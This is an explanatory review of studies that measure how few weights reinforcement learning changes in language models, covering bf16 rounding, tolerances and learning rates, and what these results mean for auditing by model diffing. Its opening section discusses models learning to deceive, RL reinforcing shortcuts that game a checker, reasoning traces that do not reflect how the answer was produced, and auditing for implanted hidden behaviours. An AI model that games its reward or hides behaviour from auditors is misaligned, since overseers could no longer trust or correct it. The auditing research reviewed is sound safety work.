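# Sparsity and Low Rank of Reinforcement-Learning Updates to Language Models, and What They Mean for Auditing

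## Fine-tuning, weight changes and the worry about opacity

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding what it does instead of showing it what to do. Developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, use it late in training. They first used it to fit a model's answers to human preferences, and more recently to improve the model at mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the result. RL changes numbers inside the model, and nobody writes those changes by hand. In 2025 researchers began to compare the numbers before and after RL. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that RL leaves most of them unchanged. That report and several related ones raised the hope that an auditor might be able to find what RL did to a model and understand it.

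### Weights, updates and the order of training

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and transforms that vector repeatedly by multiplying it with weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a rectangular table of numbers. In the product y = Wx, each entry of the output y is a weighted sum of the entries of the input x, with the weights taken from one row of W. A large model has hundreds of these matrices and billions of weights. Training computes a loss, a number that falls as the model does better, works out which way to move each weight to lower the loss, and takes a small step. It repeats this thousands of times or more.

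The update of a matrix is the difference that a stage of training leaves behind:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

The update ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix after and before fine-tuning, W_after − W_before. A weight that went from 0.50 to 0.47 has an entry of −0.03 in ΔW, and a weight that ended at its starting value has an entry of zero. For any input x, W_after·x = W_before·x + ΔW·x, so the trained matrix outputs what the old one did plus a correction. This makes ΔW natural to study, though later layers transform the correction and can magnify or cancel it.

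What counts as "before" depends on the training stage. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated through 2026) describes the usual order. The model first learns to predict the next token on a vast body of text (pretraining), then learns to reproduce example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and finally goes through RL. In the recipe current when ChatGPT appeared, developers used about 10,000 examples for SFT, trained a separate reward model on human comparisons between answers, and then ran RL against that reward model. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, went through SFT on roughly a million examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, and then a short stage of RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on about 10,000 prompts, in which an automatic checker scored the answers.

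Newer recipes are less regular. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, a large RL stage, more SFT and a final RL stage, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL. Several 2026 models start with a shared SFT stage, after which developers train separate specialists, each with its own SFT and RL, and then train one final model to match the specialists on text the final model generates. Subtracting a pretrained model's weights from the finished model's therefore gives the sum of several updates. To isolate the part due to RL, a researcher needs the copies saved immediately before and after the RL stage, and outsiders have those only if the developer published both. Throughout, "base model" means the model a given stage started from, even if it had already been through SFT.

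### Two objectives

The difference between SFT and RL fits into two formulas, which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set side by side. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\beta}\,[\log \pi(y|x)]$$

where π_β is whatever source supplied the example answers: human writers, say, or another model. The loss falls when the model makes those answers more probable. The basic form of RL for language models, the policy gradient, minimises

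$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\,[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y|x)]$$

Here the model itself generates the answers y (on-policy data), and the advantage A(x, y) is an answer's reward relative to the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. This kind of RL reweights answers the model already gives, making those with above-average reward more probable and those with below-average reward less probable.

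A toy task from the same paper illustrates the contrast. A small network labels pictures of handwritten digits, and any label of the right parity counts as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the network splits its probability among four labels as in the table, and that the picture's label in the SFT data happens to be 2. The last two columns show how far one training step pushes the score for each label, in units of the step size. The RL column is the average over many samples, with reward 1 for the right parity and 0 otherwise.

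| Label | Probability before | Right parity? | Push from SFT | Push from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | −0.60 | +0.120 |
| 8 | 0.19 | yes | −0.19 | +0.038 |
| 2 | 0.01 | yes | +0.99 | +0.002 |
| 9 | 0.20 | no | −0.20 | −0.160 |

The SFT step shifts probability toward a label the network hardly ever gave and away from two that were already correct. The RL step shifts probability away from the wrong label, and most of it goes to the label the network already gave most often. Neither formula includes a term for the number of changed weights, so if RL leaves many weights unchanged, something other than the stated objective must be the cause.

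Three algorithms recur in the studies. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy gradient method that stops pushing an answer's probability further once it has moved a set margin from its value when the model sampled the answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the group, so it does not need the extra network that PPO uses to predict rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on stored pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities relative to the base model.

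Standard DPO samples nothing from the model during training. It is called RL because it is derived from the same reward-maximising objective that the sampling methods use, as Lambert shows. Mukherjee and colleagues examined seven "RL algorithms" but mark four of them (DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO) as neither on-policy nor online. Shenfeld and colleagues instead class SimPO, a relative of DPO, with SFT as an offline method. They also test a simplified on-policy method that amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. Because the field uses "RL" loosely, a finding about it means little unless the reader knows which algorithm produced the model and where the training answers came from.

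### Two measuring tools

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over answers,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\,[\log P(y) - \log Q(y)]$$

The divergence measures how much more probable P makes an answer than Q does, averaged over answers drawn from P. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it depends on which distribution comes first. If a base model answers yes or no with equal probability and the tuned model answers yes nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37 with the tuned model first and about 0.51 with the base model first.

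Many RL recipes subtract a multiple of D_KL(π‖π_ref) from the reward to keep the new model from drifting, where π_ref is usually the model at the start of the stage. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models have since dropped this penalty. Writers apply "forward" and "reverse" KL to different pairs of distributions, so it is safer to write out the order. Lambert compares the model with the target of training. In that usage, SFT minimises the forward KL, which puts the target first, and RL with the penalty minimises the reverse KL, which puts the model first. Shenfeld and colleagues compare the tuned model with its base, and their forward KL puts the base first.

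Singular value decomposition does for matrices roughly what a prism does for light. It splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each part measures how much of the input points along one direction v, multiplies that amount by a strength σ, and sends the result out along one direction u. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions, and the strengths run from largest to smallest. The rank is the number of parts with nonzero strength. Decomposing a base model's matrix W gives its principal directions, along which it acts most strongly. Decomposing ΔW shows whether training added many separate corrections or a few dominant ones.

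### The worry

The worry about opacity applies to all trained networks. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that such systems are "grown more than they are built" and that looking inside them reveals "vast matrices of billions of numbers". He worries that developers who cannot see a model's internal mechanisms cannot rule out that it has learned to deceive, and that they cannot test for this by asking the model.

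RL adds to the worry because, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, pure outcome-based RL rewards correct outputs however the model reached them. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the model can discover solutions absent from its training data, but can also reach right answers through flawed shortcuts. In GRPO, every token of an answer usually carries the same advantage, so the update for a rewarded answer reinforces bad habits and irrelevant remarks along with the steps that mattered. The parts that do not help tend to average out only over many samples, and a bad habit that helps to satisfy the checker does not average out.

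The research organisation Ought made an older version of the argument in its essay *The spectrum* (2022). It argued that once developers optimise a whole system for one final score, the system's components lose their separate meanings and nobody can interpret them in isolation. Its example was MuZero, a game-playing program with a component that looks like a model of the game's rules. Training shaped that component only to be useful in combination with the others, so it need not represent the rules in a form a person would recognise.

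RLVR also leaves auditors a less informative record than SFT does. An auditor of SFT can read the example answers, which show what the model was trained to imitate, though not necessarily what it learned. An auditor of RLVR has a list of prompts and a checking program. If the developer logged the sampled answers, the auditor can also see which ones earned reward, but not which of their features the training strengthened. Korbak and colleagues describe the change as a loss of human contact, because nearly all the pressure on a model used to come from data that people had written or judged, and this is not true of outcome-based RL.

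Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, which the same authors regard as a valuable but fragile opportunity for monitoring. These steps only partly address the worry about opacity. RL shapes them only indirectly, through their contribution to a rewarded answer, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that they need not be what produces the answer. Even a faithful trace would show only how the model handled one prompt, not what RL had changed.

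### The hopeful argument

One response to this worry borrows an idea from software. Programmers reviewing a new version of a large program read a "diff", a list of the lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. The same practice with neural networks is called model diffing. According to the LessWrong entry *model diffing*, the name goes back to a post on the views of Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the company's interpretability team made it popular in 2024. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who reads 50 changed lines instead of a million. Shallow Review's *Model diffing*, an entry in a survey of safety research, argues that researchers can use more intensive methods on the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version because it is much smaller than the model, "since most parameters don't change". Researchers also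 hope to make use of low rank. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes to isolate an implanted behaviour by keeping only the strongest singular direction of each weight difference.

No single author states the whole argument, but its steps are these:

1. RL changes few of a model's stored weights.
2. The change has few effective directions.
3. The change falls in predictable places in the network.
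4. The model's behaviour stays close to that of the base model.
5. Therefore an auditor can find the change.
6. What an auditor can find, an auditor can explain.
7. An explanation of the change shows any unwanted behaviour that RL introduced.

The first four steps can be tested by measurement, and each can hold without the others. In particular, sparsity and low rank are different properties. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, an update that changes every diagonal entry and nothing else alters one weight in a thousand but has full rank, 1,000. An update that adds the same small number to every entry alters all million weights but has rank one. Closeness of behaviour is a separate property that concerns outputs. It is usually averaged over prompts, so a hidden response to one prompt in a million barely changes the average.

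The step from finding a change to explaining it relies most on the comparison with software. A programmer can read what a changed line of code means, but a changed weight has no meaning by itself. Amodei reports that even whole neurons mostly turned out to mix many unrelated words and concepts. Anthropic warns that its own tool is not a complete solution, because one comparison can turn up thousands of candidate differences, of which only a few may matter.

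The last step also has a limitation. Anthropic compares the auditor to an encyclopedia editor who checks only the new entries, which makes sense if the previous edition was trustworthy. If pretraining or SFT had already given the model an unwanted behaviour and RL did not change it, even a perfect explanation of the RL update would not reveal it.

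## How many stored weights change

The hopeful argument begins with a count. Take the model file from before a stage of training and the file from after it, compare them weight by weight, and work out the share that match. Mukherjee and colleagues call this share the update sparsity and define it as

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1 - \theta^0 \rVert_0}{n}$$

Here θ⁰ and θ¹ list all n weights before and after training, and ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. If 2 weights out of 10 differ, the sparsity is 0.8, or 80%.

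A sparse update does not produce a sparse model. In a sparse model most weights are zero, which can save memory and computation. If RL changes one weight in ten of an ordinary dense model, the model stays dense and needs as much memory and computation to run as before. Conversely, an engineer who shrinks a model by setting 90% of its weights to zero makes a very dense update that produces a sparse model.

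Counting changed weights ignores the size of each change, so a weight that moved by the smallest storable amount counts the same as one that doubled. It also compares the weights at only two moments, so a weight that moved away and came back counts as unchanged. Even a high sparsity can leave many changed weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, a sparsity of 80% means 1.6 billion changed, far more than anyone could inspect one at a time.

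### The survey of released models

Most of the evidence in Mukherjee and colleagues comes from models that other people had trained. They took checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from the public repository Hugging Face, paired each RL model with the model it had started from, and counted how many weights had changed. All the weights were stored in bf16. To allow for the format's limited precision, they treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, the default tolerance for gradient checks in the programming library PyTorch.

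Across ten pairs of models and seven algorithms, RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights unchanged. The figure was 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of GRPO. Three SFT stages, those of Tülu 3 at two sizes and of the mathematics model Eurus-2, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The RL results include Tülu 3 and Eurus-2, so the contrast also holds within the training of a single model. In the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3, SFT left at most 15% of weights unchanged, while the DPO stage that followed left 81.4% unchanged. In the 70-billion-weight version, DPO left 95.2% unchanged, and larger models in a family tended to have a larger share of unchanged weights.

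*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) gives the same 5% to 30% range for changed weights, the same seven algorithms and many of the same models and worked examples, so it should not count as a second measurement. Two other groups made their own counts on other RL models. One used a stricter test and found lower figures, while the other kept the tolerance of 0.00001 and found figures mostly within the survey's range.

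### What goes along with sparsity

A survey of released models cannot show why SFT and RL differ, because the models' developers also chose different data, step sizes and training lengths. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore ran their own checks.

Removing the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the new model near the old one, made little difference to sparsity. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with a variant of GRPO, the sparsity was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it. SimPO, which has no such term, also gave sparse updates. Gradient clipping, which caps the overall size of each step's gradient, reportedly made little difference either. RL also doesn't need a preceding SFT stage to produce sparse updates, since R1-Zero's were sparse without one.

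The training data made a much larger difference. Plain SFT produced a sparse update when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on its own answers, filtered by rejection sampling, with about 90% of the weights unchanged. RAFT++, an existing method that repeats this sampling and selection in rounds, left 69.4% unchanged. DPO produced a dense update in Zephyr-7b-beta, which was trained on answers unlike its own, with only about 7% of the weights unchanged (6.8% in the paper's text, 7.7% in its table).

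Their explanation is that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text it already finds probable. That would also apply to the offline algorithms DPO and KTO. They train on stored answers, but developers commonly run SFT on the same data first, so the answers are already familiar to the model when preference training begins.

Later work found sparse updates in on-policy distillation, which uses no reward for correct answers. A small student model writes the answers, and a stronger teacher model supplies its probabilities for each token as the target. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) and *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) both report that this changes a small share of the student's weights, although the student gets guidance on every token. In the second paper, giving guidance on fewer tokens generally made the update even sparser. In each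 of its nine teacher–student families, at least one variant used 0.01% to 0.1% of the tokens, changed about 10% of the weights and did at least as well as guidance on every token.

A mathematical argument also points towards the data. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, prove a limit on the average gradient g of any single weight i:

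$$|g_i| \le s\,\sqrt{F_i}$$

The diagonal Fisher information F_i measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to weight i. It depends on the model and the prompts, and the training method enters only through s. In on-policy RL, s is the typical spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt, which cannot exceed 0.5 if every reward is 0 or 1. In SFT, s depends on the ratio of an answer's probability under the source of the examples to its probability under the model. It is small when the two probabilities are close, but can grow without limit when the examples are answers the model would almost never write.

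This result explains why familiar data could keep gradients small at most weights, but not how many weights change. A high upper bound on SFT gradients does not prove that they are large. The result also covers only one step, and optimizers rescale gradients before applying them to the weights. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original survey, list near-policy data as one of several proposed explanations, along with the geometry of the pretrained weights, limited numerical precision and the choice of optimizer.

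The strongest evidence against the data explanation comes from an experiment that changed the source of the training answers and held the rest of the training fixed. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled 8-billion-weight Llama teachers into a 1-billion-weight student on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, using answers written by either the student or the teacher. They also varied the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, and ran each configuration with three random seeds. With a tolerance of 0.000001, sparsity was 85.3% to 89.6% at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 51.9% to 60.0% at 0.00005. The source of the answers made little difference, and in every matched comparison the teacher's answers gave updates at least as sparse as the student's own.

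Piskorz and colleagues then looked up the learning rates behind the original survey. The three SFT models were trained at rates between 0.000002 and 0.00002, with a median of 0.000005. The nine RL models with published rates had a median of 0.0000005, a tenth of that. The survey's SFT and RL models therefore differed in step size as well as training method.

Neither explanation fits every model in the survey. Mistral-ORPO-beta started from a pretrained model, with no SFT stage to make its stored training answers familiar, and its learning rate of 0.000008 was higher than that of either Tülu 3 SFT stage. Under either explanation, most of its weights should have changed, but 76.9% did not. The distillation experiment is also limited, because its students had at most 1.5 billion weights and learning from a teacher's full probabilities differs from learning from a written example. The list of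 learning rates does not include Zephyr or the models trained on their own selected answers, so it is unclear how much the training data explain those results.

In the released models, the split between sparse and dense updates follows the training data at least as well as it follows the label RL or SFT, and the learning rate is confounded with both. An auditor who knows only that a model was trained with RL therefore cannot assume that few of its weights changed.

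### Why a fixed tolerance misleads

The tolerance of 0.00001 would be negligible for most purposes, but it can matter here because bf16 does not space its numbers evenly. The format keeps about eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring storable values grows with their size. For values between 2^e and 2^(e+1), the gap is 2^(e−7).

Near 0.0005, adjacent storable values are about 0.0000038 apart. If training moves a weight there up by two storable steps, it changes by about 0.0000076, or 1.5% of its value. The two files then hold different numbers, but the test counts the weight as unchanged because the difference is below 0.00001. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, so the test detects even the smallest possible change. The fixed tolerance gives an exact count for weights above about 0.002 but misses some changes to smaller ones.

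If both files hold bf16 numbers, the error can run in only one direction, towards too much sparsity. How large it is depends on how many small weights a model has and how far they moved. Mukherjee and colleagues supply the means to check this in an appendix, where they repeat the count with tighter tolerances. The tightest, 0.00000001, is close to an exact comparison, since it can overlook changes only in weights smaller than about 0.000002. Some of the results:

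| Model | Algorithm | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral-ORPO-alpha | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |

Tightening the tolerance hardly changes DeepSeekMath's measured sparsity, but it lowers the PPO model's by 28 percentage points and the KTO model's by 24. It also changes the ranking: the KTO model is the sparsest in the survey at the loose tolerance, far sparser than the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3, but slightly denser than Tülu 3 at the tight one. Across all twelve models in the appendix, sparsity at the tight tolerance ranges from 50.4% to 87.6%.

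Mistral-ORPO-alpha is missing from the main survey, and even at the loose tolerance its sparsity is well below the 68.5% that the paper reports as its minimum. For SimPO, the main table lists 86.5% for the version built on Llama-3-Instruct, but the appendix lists 76.4% for that model and 86.5% for a different one. The appendix has no tighter count for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so its often-quoted 86.0% may be too high. The common claim that RL changes 5% to 30% of a model's weights holds only for the main table and its tolerance. A near-exact count shows that RL changed 12% to 50% of the weights in these models. That is still far less than the 85% or more that SFT changed, and a tighter count could only raise the SFT figure.

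### A test that scales with the weight

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They count a weight as unchanged if

$$|\hat{w} - w| \le \eta \, \max(|w|, |\hat{w}|), \qquad \eta = 0.001$$

where w and ŵ are the stored values before and after. Two different bf16 numbers always differ by more than 2⁻⁸, or about 0.39%, of the larger one (leaving aside zero and extremely tiny values). A threshold of 0.1% is safely below that. Two stored weights can pass the test only if they are identical bit for bit, whatever their size. The weight near 0.0005 that moved by 1.5% now counts as changed.

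With this test, Zhu and colleagues found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The highest figure, 91.7%, came from a 30-billion-weight model. Most of the models were newer than those in the original survey, so the lower figures could in principle be due entirely to different training rather than the test.

A later study settles this for two of them. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether several RL models can be merged by combining their weights, and also counted the changed weights. They used the fixed tolerance of 0.00001, although they label their column with the symbol for the relative measure. The RL models in the table all started from the same 1.5-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1.

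| RL model | Training data | Unchanged, relative test | Unchanged, fixed tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | mathematics | 53.8% | 77.4% |
| Archer-Code | programming | 52.5% | – |
| DeepCoder | programming | 45.5% | 70.3% |
| ProRL | mixed | 38.4% | – |
| ProRL v2 | mixed | 36.3% | – |

For DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, the choice of test alone shifts the measured share of changed weights by about 24 percentage points. RL changed more than half of DeepCoder's weights, but a test with the fixed tolerance detects changes in fewer than a third.

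The gap between SFT and RL remains under the relative count, which is the better test. The most informative comparison is between two models that other researchers trained on mathematics from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT and one with GRPO. The two perform about equally well in mathematics, but SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and GRPO left 68.3% unchanged. The difference cannot come from the starting model or from one method having taught much more mathematics, though the learning rate and other settings may have differed.

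The ranges for SFT and RL overlap when more models are included. Wu and colleagues list an SFT model, MiniMath, with 60.4% of its weights unchanged, and an RL model, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the GPG algorithm, with only 46.5% unchanged. Both figures use the fixed tolerance, so the true ones may be lower. Sparsity alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model was trained with SFT or RL.

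### More training, fewer unchanged weights

ProRL and ProRL v2, the two RL models in the table with the densest updates, were also trained for unusually long. ProRL was a project to study the effects of prolonged RL, and its run lasted more than 3,000 steps. It left 36% to 38% of weights unchanged, compared with 45.5% to 53.8% for the other runs from the same base. Length may not be the only reason, because the long runs also used a broader mix of data, including science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following.

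Comparisons within a single run avoid this problem and show the same trend. Mukherjee and colleagues followed 21 saved checkpoints of a run with PRIME, an on-policy method that also scores intermediate steps of an answer. Sparsity fell during training, then began to level off at around 80%. Wu and colleagues tracked PPO training of models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights and found that sparsity declined gradually in both. Accuracy went up and down as the number of changed weights grew. Zhu and colleagues found more changed weights at step 1,200 of their own training run than at steps 240 and 720.

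It is unclear whether the share of unchanged weights stops falling as training continues. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that training length matters mainly early on, because R1-Zero trained for more than twenty times as many steps as the PRIME model and 86.0% of its weights were still unchanged. This comparison is weak support because R1-Zero is a much larger model, a larger share of weights tends to stay unchanged in larger models, and the R1-Zero figure comes from the loose tolerance. The ProRL runs suggest that a majority of weights can eventually change, at least in a small model trained on varied data.

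Sparsity is much higher when measured over a single optimizer step than over a whole training run. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) wanted to reduce the data that computers must exchange during RL, so in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* they compared the bf16 weights before and after each step. They trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with GRPO for 400 steps. On average, about 99% of weights were bit-for-bit the same from one step to the next, and the worst step stayed above 98%. We can infer little about the finished model from these per-step figures, because if each step changed a different 1% of the weights, 100 steps would change them all.

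Training changes some of the same weights repeatedly. Between one saved PRIME checkpoint and the next, about 7% of weights changed on average. After 20 such intervals, about 20% of weights differed from their starting values, another 8% had changed and returned, and 72% showed no change at any checkpoint. If each interval had changed different weights, 20 intervals would have been more than enough to cover the whole model.

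Mukherjee and colleagues' description of that 72% as untouched throughout training is too strong, because a weight's stored value does not show everything training did to it. Miahi and Belilovsky also measured the gradients in their own runs and found that about 99% of them were nonzero at each step, although the great majority of stored values did not change.

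## Rounding and small learning rates as causes of sparsity

A weight's stored value can be the same before and after training for three reasons. Its gradient may have been zero at every step, its updates may have been too small to change its bf16 value, or updates in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after training doesn't show which of these happened.

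| Why the value is unchanged | Gradient | High-precision master weight | Stored bf16 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | zero throughout | same as at the start | same |
| Push too small to show | nonzero | slightly different | same |
| Pushes cancelled | nonzero | moved away and came back | same at the end, perhaps different in between |

Miahi and Belilovsky found that nearly all gradients are nonzero, so it is more likely that weights stay the same because their updates are lost to rounding or cancel each other out. Following one weight through a training step shows how a nonzero gradient can leave the saved value unchanged.

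### From gradient to stored weight

Nearly all language-model training uses the optimizer Adam or a close variant. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving out a correction that matters only early in training, step t works like this:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad \Delta w_t = -\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

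Here g is the gradient, η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. β₁ is usually 0.9, and β₂ is usually 0.95 or 0.999.

The division removes most of the gradient's scale, so a weight whose gradient is always 0.001 and one whose gradient is always 0.00001 both move by about η per step. The step shrinks when successive gradients cancel. For example, if the gradient alternates between +g and −g, m stays near zero while v stays near g², and the weight hardly moves. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that a step cannot exceed 10η with PyTorch's default settings, or about 1.4η with β₂ = 0.95. They argue that steps in ordinary training rarely come near 10η and are typically about η.

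In the usual mixed-precision setup, the optimizer adds this step to the fp32 master weight. The software then rounds ("casts") the master weight to the nearest bf16 value, and the model computes with the rounded copy. The next step starts from the unrounded master weight, so changes too small to alter the bf16 copy still accumulate. Each bf16 value has a rounding cell, the range of numbers that round to it, which extends halfway to the neighbouring value on each side. The bf16 copy changes only when the master weight crosses the edge of its cell. Training often starts from a bf16 file, in which case every master weight begins exactly at the centre of its cell.

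Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.000122 apart, so a master weight that starts at one of them must move about 0.000061 before it rounds to the next. At the learning rate Miahi and Belilovsky used, 0.000003, twenty full-size steps in one direction move the master weight by 0.00006, and the stored value stays the same. The twenty-first step changes the stored value by 0.000122, about twice the distance the master weight has moved. Near 0.0005, the master weight only has to move about 0.0000019, so a single step can change the stored value.

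The table extends this calculation to other weights. The last column assumes that each gradient is equally likely to push a weight up or down, so the weight's typical distance from its starting value grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

| Weight | Distance to edge of cell | Steps needed, all in one direction | Steps needed, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000019 | 1 | 1 |
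| 0.005 | 0.000015 | 6 | about 26 |
| 0.02 | 0.000061 | 21 | about 410 |
| 0.1 | 0.00024 | 82 | about 6,600 |

### One step and a whole run

Miahi and Belilovsky checked whether the weights of real models are large enough for rounding to cancel small updates. In the five models they trained, the median weight was between 0.010 and 0.018 in size. A step of 0.000003 is 1/256 of a weight of size 0.00077, which is roughly enough to change its stored value. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of weights were larger than this, so based on size alone, about 95% to 98% of stored values should stay the same after any one step. The measured share was about 99%. They attribute the difference to gradients that change sign and to master weights that lie near the centres of their rounding cells.

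The paper's main text describes these runs as using fp32 master weights, but an appendix refers to the same results as pure bf16 training. In a separate run of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with explicit fp32 master weights, more than 99.4% of the bf16 values did not change from one step to the next, so high per-step sparsity does not require the software to discard small updates.

As the arithmetic predicts, a higher learning rate left fewer values unchanged in Miahi and Belilovsky's sweep, whether they compared neighbouring steps or steps further apart. Rates above about 0.000005 made RL unstable, so the rates at which their training worked also produced sparse updates. The same effect appeared within single runs. As they raised the learning rate from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps, the share of unchanged values fell from nearly 100% to about 98%. It then recovered to between 99%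 and 99.5% although the learning rate stayed the same, which they attribute to Adam's two running averages settling. Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate in RL and report that the apparent sparsity largely disappeared, though they give no figure.

The number of weights that differ before and after training depends on how the changes from individual steps accumulate. Miahi and Belilovsky compared bf16 weights 32 steps apart and found more than 97% unchanged. If every step had changed a new random 1% of the weights, only about 72% would have stayed the same. Most changes must therefore have hit weights that had already changed, or reversed earlier changes. Rounding would produce both patterns, because small weights cross rounding edges repeatedly, and a master weight close to an edge can cross it in both directions within a few steps.

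Over hundreds or thousands of steps, more weights end up in a different cell from the one they started in. That is how 99% per step can coexist with the much lower before-and-after figures for released models, some of which kept fewer than half their weights. For a weight that starts at the centre of its cell, the before-and-after count asks whether

$$\Bigl|\sum_t \Delta w_t\Bigr| < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{gap}(w)$$

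where the sum runs over every step of training and gap(w) is the distance between neighbouring bf16 values near w. The left side depends on the training, and the right side depends only on the number format and the size of the weight.

### The same updates in different number formats

The most direct evidence for the role of rounding comes from measuring the same kind of update in several number formats. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted to send less data from the machines that train a model to those that generate its answers. They trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model in five RL settings: GRPO, two related methods, a version that generates and trains at the same time, and a version for agent tasks. Each time the training machines sent out new weights, they counted changes in both the fp32 master weights and the bf16 copies.

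In every setting, more than 99.4% of the master weights had changed and no more than 0.7% of the bf16 values had. For a GRPO run they also reported two other formats:

| Format | Significant binary digits | Values changed per synchronization |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 24 | 99.46% |
| fp16 | 11 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 8 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 3 or 4, depending on the variant | 0.07% |

For weights of ordinary size, neighbouring fp16 values are an eighth as far apart as neighbouring bf16 values, and about four times as many weights changed in fp16 as in bf16. These rows all describe GRPO training of one model, so the reward, data and algorithm do not explain the differences between them. A claim that RL "changes 1% of the weights" at each step is therefore incomplete without the number format.

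Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in four models from 8 billion to 671 billion weights, with at least 98% of bf16 values unchanged at each synchronization. They also confirmed that many of the same weights change repeatedly. Early in the 30-billion-weight run, about half of the weights that changed at a synchronization had already changed at an earlier one. By the tenth synchronization, this share had risen to roughly three quarters.

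Shenfeld and colleagues investigated why RL makes a model forget less than SFT does. One possible explanation was that RL changes fewer weights, but in their experiments this sparsity came from training in bf16. When they repeated the same training in fp32, the models performed identically and their updates showed no sparsity. The paper states both results without giving numbers.

Fp32 can record much smaller weight changes than bf16, which helps explain why the sparsity disappears in fp32. Near 0.02, neighbouring fp32 values are about 0.000000002 apart, so one step of 0.000003 covers some 1,600 of them, and almost any weight with a nonzero gradient will register as changed. The result counts strongly against the idea that RL leaves most weights alone, but it does not show that those weights moved far. If performance really was the same, the small movements that bf16 hides were not needed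 for the model's score on the new task.

For an auditor, the sparse diff therefore accurately describes the released model but is poor evidence about its training. If a developer releases and runs a model in bf16, the differences between the two bf16 files are the complete change in its weights. Hidden movement in the master weights doesn't affect that model's outputs, but it can matter later if the developer resumes training from them. A master weight that is twenty steps from the centre of its cell may need only one more step to change the released value.

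### What happens without master weights

Some training software saves memory by keeping no fp32 copy of the weights. The optimizer then adds each step directly to the bf16 weight, and rounding erases any step smaller than about half the gap to the next bf16 value. The erased steps don't accumulate, so a weight of 0.02 that receives steps of 0.000003 will never move, even after twenty thousand steps in the same direction.

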